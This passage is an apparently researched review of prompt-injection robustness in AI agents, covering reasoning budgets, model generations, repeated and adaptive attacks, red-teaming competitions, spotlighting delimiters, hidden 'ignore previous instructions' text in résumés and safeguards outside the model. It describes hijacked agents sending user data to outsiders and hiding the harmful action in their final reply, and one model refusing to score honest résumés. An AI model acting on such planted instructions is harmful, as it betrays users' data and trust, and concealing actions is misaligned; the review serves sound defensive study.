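Many recent models reason before they answer, so part of any difference between old and new models may come from reasoning rather than hierarchy training. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of reasoning within the same model, either by cutting it off after a set number of tokens or by adding the word "Wait" when the model would have stopped early.

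The researchers tested QwQ-32B on SEP, a dataset in which a document contains an unrelated extra instruction. The model ignored that instruction about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% of the time with 16,000. The prompts told the model not to follow instructions in the data, and the researchers attribute the gain mainly to this rule, which the model had more chance to apply when it reasoned for longer. This agrees with IH-Benchmark, where reasoning made a detailed warning more effective.

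Extra reasoning made no clear difference when the user directly asked for something harmful. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of such requests at every reasoning budget. Wu and colleagues suggest that these requests are ambiguous, so more reasoning doesn't resolve them.

It made matters worse when the model could call tools in the middle of its reasoning. On Phi-4-reasoning, the share of attacks that produced no unsafe call fell from 100% to about 87% as the budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Every extra token is another chance to start a bad call. If each token has a probability *p* of doing so, the chance of at least one in *L* tokens is

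1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

A *p* of about 1 in 57,000 would be enough to cause a fall to 87% over 8,000 tokens. The test was artificial, though, because the models had no real tools, only a prompt that described how to write a tool call.

Wu and colleagues also checked the reasoning text for signs of the planted instruction. By that measure, one model's robustness fell from about 90% to below 20% with longer reasoning. They point out that this is less alarming for prompt injection than it seems, because an attacker usually cares about what the model finally does.

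### Successive releases under one protocol

To see what age is worth, researchers need to run the same attacks on successive models from one developer. Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and GPT-5 while comparing their own model with commercial ones:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 20.4% | 0.2% |
| InjecAgent | 22.7% | 0.5% |
| AlpacaFarm | 0% | 1.0% |
| SEP | 37.4% | 52.6% |

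GPT-5 was far harder to hijack as an agent, but the planted instructions in SEP worked on it more often. The planted instructions in the agent benchmarks call for damaging actions, such as sending data to an outsider, while those in SEP are only off topic. Perhaps OpenAI trained GPT-5 mainly against the damage that agents can do. Several models showed the same weakness to harmless requests in IH-Benchmark. GPT-5 may also have done both the original task and the planted one more often, which still counts as a successful attack.

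Google's models changed in a similar way. Attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 27.9% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.3% on Gemini 3 Pro, but on SEP the rate fell only slightly, from 76.9% to 74.6%. Flash is the cheaper tier, so these differences may reflect size as well as age. Chen and colleagues warn that none of the figures for commercial models are directly comparable, because the companies may add defences outside the model.

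Newer releases also did better in two other tests. On IH-Benchmark, GPT 5.4 beat GPT-4o on tool conflicts, even without reasoning. In Whetlan's test of markers, DeepSeek V4 Flash beat the older V3. In the translation test by Sun and Miceli-Barone, two later OpenAI models did better than an earlier one of the same size. This last comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of age, but the models' training also differed in several ways.

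Some newer models, however, did clearly worse than older ones. In Rashidi's tests, GPT-4.1 mini was more likely than the older GPT-4o mini to print the attacker's code and to reveal the secret. Among open models, AgentDojo attacks succeeded 3.4% of the time against Qwen3-4B and 26.7% of the time against the newer and larger Qwen3.6-27B.

Part of the gap between the two Qwen models reflects competence. The newer model completed 89.7% of ordinary tasks and the older one 43.3%, so the older one would presumably fail at many of the attacker's tasks too. Dividing each attack success rate by the share of ordinary tasks completed gives 30% for the newer model and 8% for the older one, which is still a large gap. Chen and colleagues also ran the newer model with its reasoning switched off, which may have hurt its results.

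### Payloads that newer models may have seen

Comparisons between model generations have a bias that is hard to remove. Researchers publish their payloads, often with an explanation of why a model should ignore them. A later model's training data may include all of this material, and its developer may have trained it on the same benchmark or on close imitations. An old payload can then fail because the new model has learned that particular payload, while a fresh one of the same kind would work.

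A fair test would use payloads that nobody had published before the newer model finished training. Suppose an older model obeys 40% of a set of old payloads and 40% of a new set of the same kind, both published after it was trained. The newer model obeys 5% of the old payloads and 20% of the new ones. The improvement is 35 points on the old payloads but only 20 on the new ones, and the 15-point difference comes from the newer model's familiarity with the old payloads. None of the comparisons above includes this control, so nobody knows how large the bias is for any of these models.

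In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 Mini resisted every attack in a static injection test after training on IH-Challenge. People who could revise their attacks still broke 11.7% of the tasks they tried, down from 36.2% before training. These tasks differed from those in the static test, and the attackers averaged 52 attempts at each, so the figures don't measure leaked payloads. But a model with a perfect static score can still be vulnerable to other attacks.

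Comparing a fine-tuned model with its earlier version largely avoids the problem, because both were trained on the same published text. The comparison can still overstate the benefit of fine-tuning if the test payloads resemble those in the fine-tuning data.

### Cheap new models and large old ones

Such experiments are also the best way to separate training from age and size. Chen and colleagues applied their improved recipe to Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.6-27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 109 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. Before training, the planted instructions in SEP worked 96–100% of the time on all four. Afterwards they worked 4.0–6.4% of the time. A 4B model with this training was far safer on SEP than a 70B model without it, and the newest of the four had no advantage until it got the training too. (Rates so close to 100% could hide some differences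 between the untrained models.)

Commercial models are harder to judge because developers rarely publish their sizes or describe their training in detail. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI used its hierarchy training in GPT-4o mini, a cheap model. The model still scored 0 on IHEval's test of instructions planted in tool output.

Some later cheap models have done better. On the tool conflicts in IH-Benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5 mini scored well above GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship in 2024. But GPT 5 nano, from the same generation as GPT 5 mini, scored below GPT-4o. A recent small model can therefore be much safer than an old large one, but it isn't always.

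## Attackers who retry and adapt, in tests and in deployed products

An ASR usually describes a single attempt, but an attacker who can send another email when the first one fails cares about the chance that any of them works. In the 2026 public competition, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, yet it was hijacked at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

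### How a small failure rate adds up

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 2%, the attacker has a 40% chance of at least one success after 25 attempts and an 87% chance after 100. A delimiter defence that cut *p* to 0.5% would lower the chance after 100 attempts to 39%, but an attacker who made 400 attempts would again have about an 87% chance.

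Real attempts are seldom independent, because some payloads are better than others. Suppose one payload in ten works 20% of the time and the rest never work, so the average success rate is still 2%. An attacker who picks one payload at random and sends it 25 times has only a 10% chance of success, because nine times out of ten the chosen payload is useless, while one who sends 25 different payloads still has a 40% chance. At temperature 0, repeating the same text in the same context gains almost nothing, so changing the text matters even more.

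### Repeated attempts in practice

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how retrying affected attacks on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks tried to make the agent carry out five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25.

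Newer figures come from benchmarks by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the 2026 competition, and from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, including a test in which the agent controlled a graphical interface. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives results from a newer Gray Swan benchmark, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that were selected because they tended to work on several models.

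The next table compares the measured results with what the formula would predict from the rate for one attempt:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 25 | 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
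| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

Retrying helped the attacker in every case, but always less than the formula predicts. For Opus 4.5, the formula is nearly right at 10 attempts but far too high at 100. A likely reason is that scenarios differ as much as payloads do. Attacks succeed early in the easy scenarios, which leaves the hard ones for later attempts.

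In an extreme example from the Opus 5 card, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model used a graphical interface. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had carried the same 0.54% risk, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about two thirds of the scenarios. Instead, its success rate was about 7.5% in one scenario and too low to detect in the other 13. A developer who knows only the average can't tell whether an agent has a slight weakness everywhere or a serious one in a single task.

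### Size and age in the system cards

The Opus 5 card covers several current models. These are ASRs with reasoning switched on and no safeguards added outside the model:

| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 5.9% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| Coding, share of attempts | 0.31% | 0.56% | 0.45% | 7.03% |
| Graphical interface, share of attempts | 2.25% | 0.54% | 0.82% | 7.14% |
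| Web browser, share of attempts | 0.93% | 3.70% | 29.7% | 31.5% |

The ranking of these models depends on the kind of agent. Sonnet is a cheaper tier than Opus, but Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in coding and in the browser, and worse in the other two tests. Mythos 5 had one of the lowest attack success rates in coding and one of the highest in the browser, where attackers hijacked it in 71 of 129 scenarios.

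OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models fit the common belief more closely. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol (the most capable version), 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. Anthropic tested these models through OpenAI's public service, which may include safeguards that Anthropic's own models lacked in the test.

In an earlier generation, the middle-tier model was more vulnerable than the smallest one. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of a set of browser environments. Of the attacks each model encountered, 12.0% succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, 13.8% against Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against Opus 4.5. The rate was also 13.8% for Sonnet 4, the previous middle-tier release, so the newer version showed no improvement on this test.

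Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 in all four tests, which is strong evidence of progress within one tier. But the coding result may exaggerate the progress, because Gray Swan tuned the attacker on earlier models and then used it on the new ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark (20.0% against 20.8%). VentureBeat reports that on OpenAI's own test of known attacks, the robustness score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for the newer GPT-5.5. If that score is the share of attacks the model resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

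### Attacks revised against the defence

So far the attacker has mostly retried with payloads made for other models. An adaptive attacker studies the target and revises the attack. CAISI tried this too, with help from the UK AI Security Institute. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an office environment. The two teams then wrote new attacks for that model, developing them on some of the user's tasks and testing them on others. The best new attack worked 81% of the time on the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in three other environments not used for development.

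In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. In the original tests, attacks on most of these defences almost never succeeded. The adaptive attacks broke most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. They argue that a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows how it works and has plenty of computing power, as is normal in computer security.

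One of the 12 defences was spotlighting, which marks untrusted text. The researchers tested it in AgentDojo on 80 pairings of a user's task with a malicious one. The static test used AgentDojo's standard persuasive payload. In the adaptive test, an automated search revised the payload in response to the defended agent's behaviour, using up to 800 queries per pairing.

| Model | Static, no defence | Static, spotlighting | Adaptive, no defence | Adaptive, spotlighting |
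|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

On the first three models, spotlighting made no real difference to the adaptive attacker. The median number of queries before the first success rose only from 13 to 14 on Gemini and didn't change on the other two. The paper's main text gives a success rate above 95% against spotlighting, which is true of these three models but not of GPT-5 Mini.

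The GPT-5 Mini row is evidence that markers can help against an attacker who adapts. The attack success rate fell from 75% to 47% with markers, which is too large a drop for chance if the 80 combinations are roughly independent. The static test could not show this benefit because the old payload never worked on that model, even without markers. Nasr and colleagues expect that a more extensive search would break GPT-5 Mini as well. That seems likely, since they ran only one search per combination and found that results varied a lot between runs. Still, a defence that makes attacks take more effort has some value.

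The paper's description of spotlighting mentions only delimiter tokens, so the result probably applies only to plain delimiters. Spotlighting also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed from 57% to 39%. On the other three models, that share changed by about five points or less.

Training did no better against this attacker. Meta-SecAlign, which Chen and colleagues trained to ignore planted instructions, resisted 95% of the static attacks with no other defence. The search broke it 96% of the time, although it needed a median of 37 queries, compared with 14 for the ordinary Llama model. A separate attack on StruQ, an earlier defence that trains a model to ignore instructions in a marked field, succeeded every time the team tried it.

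One successful payload that the researchers published presents the malicious action as a step the agent must finish before it can do what the user asked. This fits the evidence that payloads work better when they look like part of the user's task. It also explains why repeating the user's request after the untrusted text didn't help much, since the agent carried out the attacker's steps in order to fulfil that request.

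### People against the same defences

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed payloads into a web page and watched the agent react. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. They found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against the repeated request.

Both people and the automated search attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person broke each of these, while the search broke 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had a single run. The best individual who attempted all 29 broke 75%, only slightly more than the search.

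The competition also measured how often submissions succeeded with and without spotlighting, on one task in AgentDojo's Slack environment. With spotlighting, the success rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4. On GPT-5 Mini it stayed below 1% either way. The delimiters may not have caused the increase on Gemini, because different people attacked the two versions, they chose when to stop, and somebody who had solved one version could have reused the payload on the other. But the figures give no sign that the delimiters protect models dependably.

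### What the large competitions add

A Gray Swan competition in 2025 collected more than 1.8 million attack prompts in a month, and its organisers built a benchmark from them. By mid-2026, Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the benchmark could no longer separate one good model from another, and Anthropic stopped reporting it. This usually happens to benchmarks with fixed payloads, which is a reason to keep holding competitions.

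In the 2026 competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts. Most attacks counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave the user a final reply that hid it. The published success rates are therefore lower than the rates at which models carried out the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a published rate of 8.5% but carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1–3%.

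The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Successes didn't become rarer, even on the strongest models, as they might have if each model had only a few weaknesses and the organisers discarded exact repeats. The models differ more clearly in the proportion of scenarios where at least one attack succeeded than in their attack success rates. That proportion was 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 35% for Claude Opus 4.5.

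After the competition, the organisers took 2,679 successful attacks and ran them on all the models:

| Model | Share of the collected attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning off | 35% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning on | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack on the list had already worked on at least one model. Gemini 3 Pro did far better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison slightly favours the newer model, since some of the attacks came from people targeting the older one and none from people targeting the newer one. But the organisers took at most nine attacks per model and scenario, so at most 369 of the 2,679 attacks came from people targeting Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those had worked on it again,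 about 36% of the rest would have worked too.

How well an attack transferred depended on which model it had first beaten. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, while none that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. So a developer who tests a strong model with payloads collected from weak ones will get a reassuring result even if the strong model has weaknesses. An attacker who breaks the strongest model gets a payload that is likely to work on others. Near-identical versions of one template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

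CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that more capable models were not always more robust. The organisers found a correlation of −0.31 between models' attack success rates and their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models therefore tended to be slightly safer, but with so few models this could easily be chance.

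All of these rates come from attackers with unusual advantages. They could read the whole conversation before writing the payload, they knew which action to aim for, and nobody blocked them after a failure. The organisers call their results an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to a single-turn attack. A more skilled attacker might do better, but most real attackers know less about their target.

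### Injections that resemble social engineering

Attackers have adapted to ChatGPT even though they can't inspect it. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the way fraudsters manipulate people. Early attacks simply told the model what to do. As models got better at resisting those, attackers began to supply a plausible context.

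The company's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looks like a follow-up to a meeting about a staff restructuring and lists several routine tasks. It also claims the recipient's assistant is authorised to send an employee's name and address to an outside system for a compliance check. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for information about the process for new employees.

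OpenAI gives neither the number of trials nor the model, so the 50% can't be compared with the rates in other tests. The user's request to check every source that might be relevant probably helped the attacker. The email combines a claim of authority, a business purpose and a close fit with the user's task, and the example doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

Delimiters around this email wouldn't show the assistant which parts to trust. According to OpenAI, filters that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless don't usually catch such attacks either, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context that would expose it. The company reports that most attempts to extract private information from ChatGPT fail because the model's training makes it refuse. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI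 acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Hidden text in real résumés

Many attackers are much less sophisticated. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, Akdemir and Levy published examples from résumés sent to the job site Indeed, where they work. Applicants had hidden instructions in tiny white text, telling any AI to ignore its previous instructions and recommend the applicant. Most of the phrases circulate online. This doesn't contradict OpenAI, which was describing the most effective attacks rather than the most common ones. Akdemir and Levy give no count, so we can't tell how many applicants try this.

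They then tested ten payloads of their own on five OpenAI models. Each model scored résumés against an employer's criteria, with 0 meaning that the résumé contained no evidence for a criterion. An attack counted as successful if it significantly reduced the share of zeros across 485 criteria. This differs from the usual ASR because it counts successful experiments rather than individual résumés. It can also miss small effects. If the researchers corrected for all 1,200 experiments, an attack would have had to remove roughly a third of the zeros to count.

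The study separates the markers from the rule that accompanies them, which few of the tests of delimiters do. Each row of this table covers ten payloads on five models. In every row except the last, the résumé arrived as the output of a tool:

| What the prompt contained | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No markers and no warning | 54% |
| Markers only | 48% |
| Markers and a rule to treat the marked text only as information | 30% |
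| Markers and a statement that this résumé contains an attack | 22% |
| The same, with the statement directly before and after the résumé | 12% |
| The same, with the résumé in the user's message | 4% |

Markers without a rule did almost nothing; the drop from 54% to 48% is three experiments out of 50. Most of the protection came from the warnings and from putting them close to the untrusted text. Akdemir and Levy report that telling the model every résumé contains an attack caused trouble with honest résumés only on o4-mini, which sometimes refused to give any scores. However, they looked mainly at scores of zero and leave the effect on the quality of other scores to future work.

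Averaged over all the prompts, attacks succeeded in 0.8% of experiments on o4-mini, 9.6% on GPT-4.1, 20.8% on o3-mini, 48.7% on GPT-4.1 nano and 52.1% on GPT-4.1 mini. Within the GPT-4.1 family, the full-size model was by far the safest, but mini was no safer than nano, the smallest. With the best prompt, none of the ten attacks succeeded on GPT-4.1 mini and two succeeded on nano. Akdemir and Levy conclude that smaller models such as GPT-4.1 mini need more deliberate protection. The result of zero out of ten on mini is weak evidence of complete safety, because the true rate could be as high as about 26% and nobody revised the payloads after seeing the defence.

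### Limits outside the model

For attacks it can't reliably recognise, OpenAI limits what a deceived model can do. The company compares an agent to a customer support employee who can give refunds. Some customers will lie successfully, so the employer's software caps the refund whatever the employee believes. OpenAI looks for places where untrusted text could lead an agent to take a dangerous action, such as sending data to a third party. If ChatGPT is about to transmit information from the conversation, a separate check either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer.

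The village hall summariser needs very little access. If the software around it can only fetch the minutes and display a reply, a payload can spoil the summary or replace it with unrelated text, but it can't forward the committee's bank details to anyone. This holds however effective the payload is, because the software enforces the limit regardless of what the model outputs.

Some systems apply the same idea to more complicated tasks by fixing the sequence of tool calls before the model reads any untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their attacks because in most of their scenarios the attack could not have succeeded. They add that the approach suits only some tasks and makes agents noticeably less useful. An agent that has to read an email to learn what to do next can't plan every step in advance. Even within fixed limits, an attacker could still get a refund just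 under the cap, or change the amount of a payment the user wanted to make.

Other safeguards outside the model judge text, so they have their own failure rates. Anthropic's strongest protection for its browser products combines detectors that inspect incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. With both switched on, none of 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 3.70% without them. The Decoder's headline is based on this result, which applies to the whole product rather than to the model. The attacks in that test don't seem to have been adapted to get past the safeguards. Nasr and colleagues gave their attack search access to the verdicts of four other detectors, and it got past three of them more than 90% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and past the fourth 71% of the time.

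Safeguards that catch only some attempts are still valuable if getting caught ends the attack. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed attempt has a probability *d* of leading somebody to block the attacker. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding (*p*) and a 10% chance of getting the attacker detected and blocked (*d*), the attacker's overall chance of success is about 17%, even with unlimited attempts. Without detection, it would approach 100% as attempts continued. If delimiters then cut *p* to 0.5%, with detection still at 10%, the overall chance falls to about 5%. This calculation assumes that a blocked attacker can't return under another name, which is often false on the open internet.

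Delimiters are worth keeping in practice because they add only a few tokens and can reduce *p*. They work best against people who don't adapt, such as an applicant who pastes in a phrase from the internet and never learns what the model did with it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses them too, combining spotlighting with filters and with a system that tracks where information came from and enforces fixed rules about where it may go.

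Limits on a model's data and tools matter more when the model is weak. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human employee, but says using one isn't always feasible or cost-effective. A developer who chooses a cheaper or older model can test it with warnings close to the untrusted text, as Akdemir and Levy did. The developer can also give it access to less data and fewer tools.
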